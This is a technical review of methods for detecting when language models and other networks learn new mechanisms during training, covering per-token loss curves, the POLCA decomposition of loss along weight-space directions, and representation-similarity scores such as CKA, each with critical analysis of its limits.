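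Tokens' ages of acquisition had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. A lucky batch of training text can't explain a sudden drop that recurs when the text is in a different order. Chang and colleagues conclude that models can learn some things only after reaching a certain state. This is a good reason to investigate sudden drops, although the change of state need not be a new circuit.

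An early age of acquisition can also mean that the model barely learned the token. The researchers picked out 122 tokens that had some of the earliest ages but were very unlikely to follow the preceding four tokens. For 96% of them, the model never improved on chance by more than 5%. Their loss curves reached the halfway point early only because the total drop in loss was so small.

### The sigmoid model

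Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, describe each token's curve with a single S-shaped drop, or sigmoid. For token $i$ at step $t$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell_i(t)\approx\ell_i^{\text{post}}+\frac{\Delta_i}{1+e^{\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}$$

The learning time $\tau_i$ is the step at the middle of the drop, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss after it. The sharpness $\lambda_i$ determines how long the drop lasts. 80% of it takes about $4.4/\lambda_i$ steps, or 440 steps at a sharpness of 0.01 per step. Wang and colleagues let $\Delta_i$ be negative because the loss on some tokens rises. They use the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main change in a noisy curve and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

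The study includes over 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. Most of these runs test the effect of the amount of training data (50 runs) or model size (60 runs), rather than comparing checkpoints of one network. The main evidence about checkpoints comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens.

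In this model, the average of the fitted sigmoids closely matched the measured validation loss. As a stricter test, Wang and colleagues counted how many tokens had a learning time near each step, replaced every token's own drop in loss with the same average drop, and added these up. This reconstruction closely matched how fast the real loss fell. In a 19-million-parameter model, with four combinations of training data and tokenizer, it explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in that speed. The shape of the overall curve therefore depends mostly on when tokens improve, and much less on differences in how they improve.

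The evidence that learning times agree across seeds is weaker. The researchers show example tokens whose losses drop at similar times in three runs, but they give no correlation, so the correlation of 0.84 from Chang and colleagues is the better figure. The researchers do report a correlation of 0.87 between the orders in which a small model learned arithmetic problems under two mixtures of easy and hard problems. The order was less stable for problems learned late.

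Wang and colleagues also used learning times to change the training data. They took the learning times of a billion tokens from a 290-million-parameter reference model and scored each text by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-scoring texts and fewer of the low-scoring ones, and the validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. In the arithmetic task, extra problems helped most if their learning times were close to the current step, and problems with much earlier or later learning times helped little.

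So learning times contain information about what a model is ready to learn. But the speed-up doesn't require discrete mechanisms, since a model that improved gradually on every text would probably also benefit from seeing more of the texts it was improving on fastest.

### Does every curve contain a step?

Before inferring a shared mechanism from a shared drop in loss, we need to check that each token's loss dropped abruptly. A sigmoid fit returns a learning time for any curve, including a straight line. Over an interval of $2/\lambda$ steps around its centre, a sigmoid differs from a straight line by less than 2% of its total drop, so a token that improves steadily throughout training can get a good fit with a learning time near the middle of the run. We can detect this from the fit's low sharpness, but not from the learning time alone.

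The match with the overall loss isn't conclusive either, because any family of curves that fits single tokens well will also reproduce their average. The drops also look alike when lined up, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If we shift many noisy curves so that the steepest fall in each is at zero, their average will fall at zero even if the curves are random.

The right control is to fit other shapes, such as a straight line or a power law, and compare how well each predicts the loss at checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues argue from example curves that single tokens don't follow power laws, but they report no formal comparison. They published a million curves, so other researchers could do the comparison.

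Michaud and colleagues suggest that sharp drops on single tokens may be noise, and propose repeating runs with different seeds. The five runs of Chang and colleagues partly address this, because the same peaks and dips recur across them. Averaging a token's loss over seeds would be a poor test, though, because the average hides a drop that comes at a somewhat different step in each run, as in the table above.

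### Tokens of similar frequency

Token frequency can make unrelated losses fall at the same time. Suppose a model needs about 1,000 examples each to learn a certain surname and a certain chemical term, and each appears once in a million tokens. The loss on both will drop after about a billion tokens, even if learning one doesn't help the model learn the other.

This is a serious problem in practice. Chang and colleagues found that the logarithm of a token's frequency explains 76% of the variance in age of acquisition. Adding five more features, including how likely the token is given the four tokens before it, raised this only to 78%.

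Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied over 1,400 checkpoints of transformer, Mamba and RWKV models. They compared the models' predictions with three simple quantities: a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that a model gave to words. All the models went through similar phases, first matching word frequencies and then the statistics of longer and longer word sequences.

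Mamba and RWKV don't have a transformer's attention heads, so they can't form the usual induction circuit. But when Michaelov and colleagues trained all three architectures on the same text, the log-probabilities from different architectures correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. Similar curves can therefore come from the statistics of the text, whatever components a network uses to learn those statistics. The figure of 98% doesn't rule out other explanations, since it is a maximum and describes probabilities at single checkpoints rather than the timing of drops. A network also needs some mechanism to predict from word sequences.

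Frequency doesn't explain all of the agreement between runs. If the noise in each run is independent, the figures from Chang and colleagues imply that, among tokens of equal frequency, ages of acquisition would still have a correlation of roughly 0.5 between runs. Any evidence of shared mechanisms would have to come from this remaining agreement.

Researchers could match tokens for frequency and for their probability after the preceding words, then check whether the losses in a proposed group still drop together more often than those of other matched tokens. Chang and colleagues controlled for frequency when they predicted summary measures such as forgetting, but they did not group the curves with that control. Wang and colleagues partly controlled for frequency in one version of their arithmetic task, where problems of ten different lengths were equally common. The model still learned the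 short problems before the long ones. Frequency can't explain that order, but the result doesn't show that problems of the same length share a mechanism.

### Several skills behind one token

Predicting a token may require more than one skill. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token's learning time is roughly when the model learns the last skill needed to predict it. If so, the earlier skills produce smaller drops in the token's loss that a single sigmoid mostly doesn't fit, and two tokens with the same learning time may share only the last skill.

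In language models, the loss on a single token often seems to fall in several steps. Michaud and colleagues compared losses on single tokens across the Pythia language models, which come in different sizes. Some losses dropped at one particular size, but most improved at several. They call the first kind of token "monogenic" and the second "polygenic", after traits that depend on one gene or on many. They compared model sizes rather than checkpoints, so their results don't directly show how many times a token's loss drops during training.

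One control is to allow several drops per curve and test whether the extra ones recur across seeds. Chang and colleagues used curves flexible enough to show several drops, and many of the peaks and dips recurred, but they did not trace separate drops to separate skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found that clustering raw loss curves on three-digit addition recovered the position of a digit but not the skill of carrying, so they went further and split each loss by directions in weight space. In their 40-million-parameter model of English, clusters of raw loss curves showed sudden changes only very early in training.

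Chang and colleagues also point out that a model may predict a token equally well at two checkpoints in different ways, for example by using the token's frequency at first and its context later. No fit to the loss curve can reveal this change, so detecting it requires other measurements.

### Skills that arrive together

Even if two tokens are equally frequent and each depends on a single, different skill, the model may learn both skills at the same time. Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that clustering would then merge the tokens that depend on one skill with those that depend on the other.

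Gradients offer one way to separate tokens whose losses drop together. The gradient for a token lists how its loss would respond to a small change in each weight. If a model uses the same components for two tokens, their gradients should be similar, at least for the weights in those components. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, using a Pythia model with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. Many groups made sense, including one in which the model continued a numerical sequence with a different number each time. Most groups consisted of predictions of the same token, usually for a similar reason. The researchers call the method crude and applied it only to a finished model. None of these studies compared the gradients of tokens whose losses dropped together at the checkpoints around the drop.

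Another control is to make one proposed skill rarer in the training data. The loss on that skill's tokens should then drop later, while tokens whose loss only happened to drop at the same time should keep roughly their original timing. Wang and colleagues changed the mixture of arithmetic problems, but they compared the overall learning order and did not test whether particular groups moved together.

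The most direct way to test whether a group of tokens shares a mechanism is to disable the suspected components and see whether the loss rises on the whole group, and rises less on matched tokens outside it. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads in this way to connect induction heads with the use of context. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a test, so the shared drops in loss they found are good candidates for new mechanisms, but not yet evidence of which tokens share one.

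## Can splitting the loss by directions in weight space separate skills that are learned together?

Grouping loss curves can't separate two skills that a model learns at the same time, but the skills may still depend on different changes to the weights. To separate such skills, Kangaslahti and colleagues use Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which splits each token's loss curve into a few dozen curves, each for one direction in weight space. A direction is a way of changing all the weights at once in fixed proportions.

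### Dividing up a change in loss

POLCA modifies an earlier method, Loss Change Allocation (*LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which credits changes in the loss to individual weights. A weight's credit over a short stretch of training is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, multiplied by the change in the weight. The credits of all the weights add up to roughly the total change in loss.

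POLCA applies the same idea to any direction $b$ of unit length, and to one token at a time. Let $\delta$ be the change in the weights between two checkpoints, and let $g_x$ be the gradient of the loss on token $x$ at the first of them. The first-order credit for $x$ along $b$ is

$$(b\cdot g_x)\,(b\cdot\delta)$$

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. Suppose they moved by 0.02 along $b_1$ and by 0.05 along $b_2$:

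| Token | Slope along $b_1$ | Slope along $b_2$ | Credit to $b_1$ | Credit to $b_2$ | Total change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | −10 | +4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

The losses on A and B fall by the same amount, so their loss curves look identical, but their credits differ. The loss on C doesn't change, because movement along one direction lowers it as much as movement along the other raises it.

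The first-order formula treats the slope as constant between the checkpoints, which is inaccurate in directions where the loss curves sharply. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore add a second-order correction, equal to half the curvature times the squared distance moved. Calculating the curvature separately for every token would take too much compute, so they scale the curvature of the average loss by how much the token's slope changed between the checkpoints, relative to the average slope. The result is close to using the mean of the token's slopes at the two checkpoints. Their derivation assumes that the average loss and each token's loss have the same principal directions of curvature, which they consider unlikely. The correction made little difference to their results.

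### Finding the directions and grouping the tokens

The directions come from the Hessian, whose top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Kangaslahti and colleagues take the top eigenvector at an early checkpoint. At each later checkpoint, they project out the directions they already have, then take the top eigenvector of what remains. The resulting directions, one per checkpoint, are all perpendicular to each other. They use every direction for the whole training run, including the steps before the checkpoint it came from.

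For each direction, they then add up each token's credits, beginning at the start of training. The running total is the token's projected loss, which starts at zero and falls when movement along that direction helps to predict the token. If the average projected loss along a direction rises over training, they discard the direction, because it probably reflects oscillation. For each remaining direction, they also discard every token whose own projected loss rises.

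A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups of similar curves among those that remain and labels the rest as outliers. It runs separately for each direction, so the same token can belong to different groups along different directions.

### What counts as a hidden breakthrough

Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it happens after the overall loss has flattened out. To date a breakthrough in a curve $f$, they find the step $t$ that maximises

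$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

This compares the change over the next $\Delta$ steps with the change over the previous $\Delta$. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these dates over its tokens is later than $\tau$, the step where the overall loss flattens. The arithmetic experiment ran for 10,000 steps, with $\Delta = 100$ and $\tau = 1{,}000$.

This definition is looser than its name suggests. Every curve has a step where the expression is largest, even a curve of pure noise. If noise scattered these steps evenly over the run, their average would be about 5,000, and the cluster would count as having a hidden breakthrough. A few late tokens can have the same effect. If 90% of a cluster's tokens are dated to step 500 and 10% to step 8,000, the average is 1,250. Applying the formula as written to a falling loss also gives the step where the drop levels off, not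 where it begins. Interpreting the count therefore requires the curves and a baseline showing how many hidden breakthroughs appear by chance.

### Carrying digits in addition

In *Loss in the Crowd*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2024) first tested POLCA on arithmetic alone. In the later version of the experiment, a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters learned to add two three-digit numbers. For 348 + 275, it should output the four tokens 0, 6, 2 and 3. The model must carry a one from the column to the right to get the 6 and the 2, but not the 3. The researchers followed 5,000 output tokens from 1,250 sums, using 50 Hessian directions.

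To measure how well a method isolates carrying, they used the homogeneity of its best cluster, meaning the share of that cluster's tokens that involve a carry. They excluded clusters dominated by the thousands digit, where carrying just means predicting a 1 instead of a 0.

| Curves that were clustered | Highest carry homogeneity | Share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.514 | 0 |
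| Change in raw loss | 0.524 | 0 |
| Credits to 50 single weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| Credits to 50 random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| Squared slopes along the Hessian directions | 0.664 | 0.284 |
| First-order credits to the Hessian directions | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA, with the second-order correction | 0.973 | 0.355 |

If the digits are random, about 47% of the tokens in the tens and hundreds places involve a carry, so a homogeneity of 0.514 is close to what a random group of these tokens would have. The best POLCA cluster consists almost entirely of carry tokens and contains 74% of those that HDBSCAN didn't exclude as outliers.

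The comparison with raw loss somewhat favors POLCA, because clustering the raw loss produced only two clusters, while POLCA produced a separate set for each direction and, as the appendix confirms, the reported figure is the maximum over all of them. But chance alone can't explain the gap. Each cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens, and among 150 random groups of that size, the highest share of carries would typically be around 0.58. Finding a high score also didn't require searching many directions, since the second one already had a cluster with a homogeneity of 0.90.

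The random directions are the more informative comparison because there are equally many of them. They reached 0.902, so most of the improvement over raw loss comes from splitting the loss along many directions rather than from choosing directions of high curvature. The remaining advantage may be partly due to tuning, since Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings, and preferred the Hessian directions to several alternatives, based on what worked best on this task. Single weights did worse than random directions, perhaps because 50 weights out of 9 million are a very small sample of what the network learned.

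Hidden breakthroughs, by contrast, are rare along random directions and common along Hessian directions, even with squared slopes, which ignore how far and which way the weights moved. Kangaslahti and colleagues also attribute this result mostly to the choice of directions. It suggests that the count isn't just noise, since noise should affect random directions too. But 45 of the 50 Hessian directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000, so they were selected for being sharp late in training, the same period that is searched for breakthroughs. It is somewhat reassuring that the dates of the breakthroughs don't simply match the checkpoints that supplied the directions. A stricter control would be to shuffle the credits in time within each curve and count the clusters that still qualify.

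### Discarded tokens

For each direction, the filter removed the tokens whose projected loss rose, on average 2,361 of the 5,000. This could partly separate the skills before clustering begins. If moving along a direction lowers the loss on sums that involve a carry and raises it on the others, the filter would leave mostly carry tokens, however HDBSCAN then grouped them. This is a legitimate way to find the skill, because the filter doesn't use the carry labels. But comparing the homogeneity of the clusters with that of all the tokens that pass the filter would show how much the clustering adds.

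The filter also removes evidence about mechanisms that lower the loss on some tokens but raise it on others. For example, the loss on "Mrs Potter" rose when the induction circuit formed. If the projected loss on "Potter" also rose, POLCA would discard that token, even though the rise is one of the clearest signs of what the model had learned.

### Grammar in Wikipedia text

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They followed 12,600 tokens and kept 26 of the 30 directions they found. Three of the directions each had a distinct cluster: words such as "from" after the first clause of a sentence, repeated line breaks, and commas after parenthetical phrases. Several clusters showed sudden changes in projected loss while the raw loss was smooth. Clustering the raw loss revealed only a simple skill, continuing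 nouns made of several tokens.

Nobody had labelled the skills in this text, so the researchers labelled the clusters by parts of speech. They tagged each token and the three tokens before it, then looked for the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of a cluster at a given position. Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label, meaning one with at most two tags. They then refined the labels by hand, using the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre.

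The figure of 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret without knowing how often arbitrary clusters would get a simple label. A cluster can qualify at any of four positions, a direction needs only one such cluster, and nouns and punctuation are common in Wikipedia text. Randomly assigning the same tokens to clusters of the same sizes would provide a baseline. The figure also doesn't mean that POLCA found 22 different skills, because repeated line breaks formed a cluster along more than one direction. The four remaining directions may still contain skills, because parts of speech can't describe a skill such as recalling a fact.

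Along one direction, two clusters moved in opposite ways. One contained appositive noun phrases, which rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar but non-appositive phrases after a comma, such as items in a list. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) describes a related pattern, in which groups of unusual examples pull the weights in opposite directions. A model that can't yet distinguish the two kinds of phrase might get worse at one as it gets better at the other. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that such oscillation reflects competing skills, but the opposite movements could also come from a single skill that the model hasn't finished learning.

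### Do the sharpest directions matter for learning?

The reason for using Hessian directions goes back to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), which found that the gradient soon becomes concentrated in the few directions of greatest curvature. This suggested that most learning happens in those directions, but later experiments contradict that. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), researchers trained small image classifiers and then kept only the part of each update in the sharpest directions, and the training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part, the loss fell as it does in ordinary training. *BSFA* (2025) reports that rescaling the updates in the sharp directions hardly affected training speed, while rescaling the other updates affected it strongly.

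A direction in weight space can have a large gradient but account for little of the loss. For example, if the loss is $50u^2+\tfrac{1}{2}v^2$, then at $u=0.03$ and $v=1$ the gradient is three times as large along $u$ as along $v$, but $u$ accounts for only 0.045 of the loss and $v$ for 0.5. Training noise keeps pushing the weights back and forth along the steep $u$ direction, while lasting progress happens along $v$.

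This is a problem for POLCA, which takes the single sharpest remaining direction at each checkpoint. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the very top eigenvectors probably reflect oscillation, so they discard directions where the average projected loss rises. They also keep adding directions after projecting out the earlier ones. Because POLCA follows the same directions throughout training, a direction that is sharp at step 2,000 may have been fairly flat at step 500, when the model could still make progress along it. The image experiments don't rule out this earlier progress, but they make high curvature a weak reason to expect a direction to correspond to a skill.

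### Directions that mix skills

Even if all the learning happens within the chosen directions, a single direction may not correspond to a single skill. In the example with tokens A and B, suppose we replace $b_1$ and $b_2$ with the perpendicular directions $(b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(b_1-b_2)/\sqrt2$. The weights and losses stay the same. But along the first new direction, the credits are −0.35 for A and −0.14 for B, so both tokens seem to benefit from the same change. Along the second, the credits are +0.15 for A and −0.06 for B, so A seems to get worse. Which tokens appear to share a skill therefore depends on the choice of directions.

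Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that a Hessian eigenvector could combine many concepts, and that non-perpendicular directions might separate them better. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, learn such directions from the data. For each input, they compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the network's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then train a set of directions so that a few are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. In toy networks that performed several known computations, the method recovered the corresponding directions almost perfectly, even when the computations shared weights.

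Chrisman and colleagues also tested the effect of moving a network's weights along one learned direction. In a toy network that compressed and reconstructed five features, this mainly changed the outputs for inputs that contained the corresponding feature. Their method analyses a single network, so it doesn't by itself show when a computation appeared. A similar test would be valuable for POLCA. Researchers could undo the finished addition model's movement along the direction that isolates carrying, then check whether the model gets worse mainly at sums with a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues hope that the directions will help to locate mechanisms in the weights, but their experiments don't go beyond finding the clusters.

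### Tokens that need several skills

POLCA was partly a response to what Michaud and colleagues call polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several skills. To predict the 2 in 0623, for example, the model has to add the tens digits and carry a one from the units. If it learns the two skills at different times, the loss on that token may fall twice.

The loss on some tokens improves at several model sizes. This is evidence that predicting those tokens draws on several skills only if skills are discrete and larger models add skills to those of smaller ones. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth learning process might be a simpler explanation than many discrete skills affecting the prediction of every token.

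Their own method for finding skills, clustering the gradients of single tokens, doesn't handle polygenic tokens well because it assigns each token to exactly one group, as if it needed only one skill. It divides the tokens into 400 groups whose gradients have small angles between them. To make the one-skill assumption more plausible, they used only tokens that the model already predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. POLCA clusters tokens separately for each direction, so a token can belong to several groups. It also provides information about when the model learned the skills, which gradients from a finished model can't provide.

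Both methods assume that shared components produce similar gradients. Michaud and colleagues checked this on their synthetic network, where gradients were more similar on average within a subtask than between subtasks. For language, however, they excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier sequence, because these were very common and early experiments suggested that the method had trouble grouping them. This is discouraging for gradient similarity, since the induction circuit, which does this copying, is the best-understood mechanism in language models. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report whether POLCA does better on it.

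POLCA can also miss a skill that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose the loss is $1-uv$, where $u$ and $v$ measure how well the model has learned two such skills. If $u$ rises from 0 to 1 while $v$ is still 0, the loss stays at 1 and the slope along $u$ is zero, so POLCA attributes no change in loss to $u$. When $v$ then rises to 1, POLCA attributes the entire drop to $v$. It would date the second skill correctly but miss the first, even with well-chosen directions.

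This happens in trained networks too. *Quiet feature learning in algorithmic tasks* (2026) found intermediate computations in the models' representations before the task loss had fallen at all. Disabling individual features showed that the models needed them for the task. No method of splitting the loss can reveal such a feature when it forms, because the loss has not yet changed.

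## Does a drop in representation similarity mean that something new has formed?

A feature can form inside a network before any loss changes, so it makes sense to compare representations directly. Researchers run two checkpoints on the same inputs, record the output vectors of the same layer in each, and score how similar the two sets are. A drop in the score shows that the layer has changed, but many such changes don't involve a new mechanism.

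### CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance

Put the layer's activations at the earlier checkpoint in a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per unit. Do the same for the later checkpoint in $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. We get the same number by making a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs at each checkpoint, treating the two tables as long vectors, and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional.

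Rotating all the vectors leaves their dot products unchanged, so it doesn't change CKA. This matters because a network can carry out the same computation with a rotated residual stream. Uniform scaling, which multiplies every dot product by the same number, doesn't change CKA either. Activations often grow during training, and a later normalisation layer can cancel that growth.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combination of units at one checkpoint that correlates best with some combination at the other, then the next best pair, and so on. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) defines the score as the sum of the squared correlations divided by the number of dimensions in the smaller representation. CCA gives faint and strong directions the same weight, so it ignores any invertible linear change, including one that stretches some directions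 more than others. The score therefore stays the same if training only makes a faint direction a hundred times stronger, even though later layers may then start to use it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether a score should ignore such changes, since batch normalisation makes them and they affect what a network does.

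Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first keeps only the strongest directions at each checkpoint, which makes the result less sensitive to noise. Its inventors used it in 2017 to compare networks during training with their finished versions, and Saphra and Lopez applied it to language models in 2019. Most of the later studies use CKA, partly because it could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, which several older scores could not do.

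The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_R\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F$$

Here $R$ can be any rotation or reflection. The distance ignores scale only if researchers first scale both matrices to the same total size.

### Reading phases from a matrix of checkpoints

To follow a whole training run, researchers compute the score for every pair of checkpoints and display the results as a coloured grid. Scores on the diagonal are 1 because each checkpoint is compared with itself. If the layer changes steadily, the scores fall gradually with distance from the diagonal. Suppose instead that checkpoints 1 to 5 all score above 0.95 with one another, as do checkpoints 6 to 10, but pairs with one checkpoint from each group score about 0.6. The grid then shows two bright blocks, which researchers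 interpret as two phases with a rapid change between checkpoints 5 and 6.

A boundary between blocks therefore marks a time when the layer changed quickly compared with the periods before and after. Cutting the learning rate can also produce a block, because the weights move more slowly. If a layer changes more and more slowly throughout training, most of the later checkpoints will form one large block on a linear time axis, but may not on a logarithmic one.

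In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) made such grids for image classifiers. In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. They measured CKA on 2,048 test images, using every epoch up to 300, every third epoch up to 900 and every fifth epoch after that.

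Sharon and Dar divided training into three phases. The network first learns general features, then memorises atypical or mislabelled examples, and finally continues to train after fitting nearly everything. The second boundary is the epoch when the training error falls below 0.001, so it doesn't depend on CKA. But they found no clear mathematical rule for the first boundary that worked in every experiment, so they marked it by hand with the help of the CKA grids. It lies near the steepest fall in the error on atypical examples. Since the grids helped to place this boundary, its agreement with the blocks in the grids is only weak evidence that the blocks show when memorisation begins.

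The blocks matched the phases in ResNet-18's first layer and at the end of its fourth group of layers, but not in every layer between. In a vision transformer, they matched in nine of the twelve layers, and the layers changed at about the same time. The blocks were also clearer with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. So whether a transition is visible depends on the layer, the architecture and the optimiser. Even where the blocks match the phases well, the network could memorise unusual images without forming a new mechanism, in the sense of an identifiable computation.

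Similar-looking grids sometimes compare layers instead of checkpoints. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in a language model at three points in training. The blocks in their grids are groups of layers with similar representations, and these blocks became more distinct as training went on. A block in such a grid doesn't show when a phase began, although comparing the three grids shows that the layers were becoming less alike.

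### How much does one new feature lower the score?

Suppose a layer represents 100 features that are equally strong and uncorrelated over the test inputs. By the next checkpoint it has gained one more feature of the same strength, and the old ones haven't changed. Each feature shared by both checkpoints adds 1 to the numerator of CKA, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{101}}=\sqrt{\frac{100}{101}}\approx0.995$$

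The layer may now contain the output of a new circuit, but the score has fallen by only half a percent. CCA does even worse, with a score of exactly 1, because all 100 original features still have a perfect match and the smaller number of dimensions is 100.

New features are often weaker than old ones. If the new feature's variance is $s$ times that of each old one, CKA becomes $1/\sqrt{1+s^2/100}$. To compare the Procrustes distance $d$ with CKA, we can scale both matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1 and take $1-d^2/2$, which gives $1/\sqrt{1+s/100}$.

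| Variance of the new feature, relative to each old one | Fall in CKA | Fall in the Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |

If the new feature has a tenth of the variance, CKA falls by only a hundredth as much, while the Procrustes score falls by a tenth as much. Procrustes is therefore better at detecting weak features, although its score still changes very little.

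The choice of inputs has a similar effect. An on-off feature that is active on 1% of the inputs has only about 4% of the variance it would have if it were active on half. In this example, its arrival would lower CKA by less than 0.00001. Text with many repeats would make a copying circuit easier to detect, but a researcher would have to already suspect such a circuit to choose that text.

### Better performance with almost the same representations

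In a study of reinforcement learning (RL), the CKA score changed little while performance changed substantially. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) first trained language models further on about 27 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code and science. They call this stage mid-training. They then used RL to reward correct answers. To compare the stages, they ran the models on 200 texts from each of three sources, averaged each layer's activations over each text, and computed CKA. They also tested the models on 200 mathematics problems held out of the RL training.

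| Model | Lowest CKA in any layer before and after RL, on mathematics prompts | Correct before RL | Correct after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

On ordinary web text and Wikipedia, the similarity scores were at least 0.9998. Runwal and colleagues conclude that RL works within the representations that mid-training created. Consistent with this, they also found that RL changed only about 5% of the weights by more than 1%. The models may have learned to use existing mechanisms more reliably.

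But CKA can't rule out a new mechanism here. In the example with 100 features, a score of 0.9993 would still be consistent with a new feature that has 37% of the variance of each old one. Averaging over a whole text also dilutes any feature that is active at only a few positions. The mathematics texts were prompts, while the correctness scores came from solutions that the models wrote, typically 1,200 to 1,800 tokens long. A mechanism for checking intermediate steps might do nothing until the model has written some.

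Granite began to solve programming problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts before RL. This may not be a new ability, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time.

In Nemotron-H, mid-training reduced CKA to about 0.41 in one late layer on mathematics prompts, while the share of correct answers fell from 66.6% to 61.6%. RL later raised accuracy by 21.4 points with almost no change in CKA. The model began writing much longer solutions after mid-training, so something substantial had changed, but the size of the drop in CKA was a poor guide to whether the model had improved at the task.

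Representations can also settle early in ordinary training. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The inputs identified cities by arbitrary numbers and did not include their coordinates. In the angle task, the model grouped nearby cities during a plateau in the loss, then arranged them to reflect the map as the loss dropped. After roughly 15% of training, the arrangement stayed nearly fixed while accuracy continued to rise.

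Park judged this from plots of the first few principal components at six checkpoints, not from CKA between checkpoints, and so could have missed smaller changes in other directions. The plots also show only the representations of single cities. To answer a question about an angle, the model has to combine the representations of three cities, and that computation may have continued to develop at later token positions. The result is still a good reason not to treat a stable representation of the inputs as a sign that learning has finished.

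### Large drops with nothing new

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing new has formed. If one of the 100 equally strong features in the earlier example grows until its variance is ten times as large, CKA falls to 0.77. That drop is about 46 times the drop caused by a new feature of ordinary strength. Yet the layer's effect on the rest of the network stays the same if the weights that read the feature shrink by a factor of about 3.2.

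A dominant direction can also hide real changes. If a representation has the 100 ordinary features plus one with 100 times the variance of each, CKA is still 0.99 after new, unrelated features replace all 100 ordinary ones. This is because the dominant feature's squared variance is 100 times the sum of the others' squared variances. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding et al., 2021) makes this criticism, finding that CKA mostly reflects the largest singular values, which correspond to the representation's strongest directions.

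A single unusual input can also have a large effect on CKA. With 1,000 inputs and 100 equally strong features, moving one typical input to ten times its original distance from the centre, in the same direction, lowers CKA to about 0.70. The other 999 inputs haven't moved relative to one another, and a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the centre would still put the moved input on the same side.

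Davari and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2022. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) recounts their finding that CKA responds when part of the data is shifted, even if the classes remain just as easy to separate with a linear boundary. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a stronger demonstration, in which researchers altered the representations in several layers to produce CKA scores chosen beforehand, while the networks' behaviour hardly changed. Ordinary training may rarely produce anything like these deliberate manipulations, but they show that neither a low score nor a striking pattern in a grid is enough to establish a functional change.

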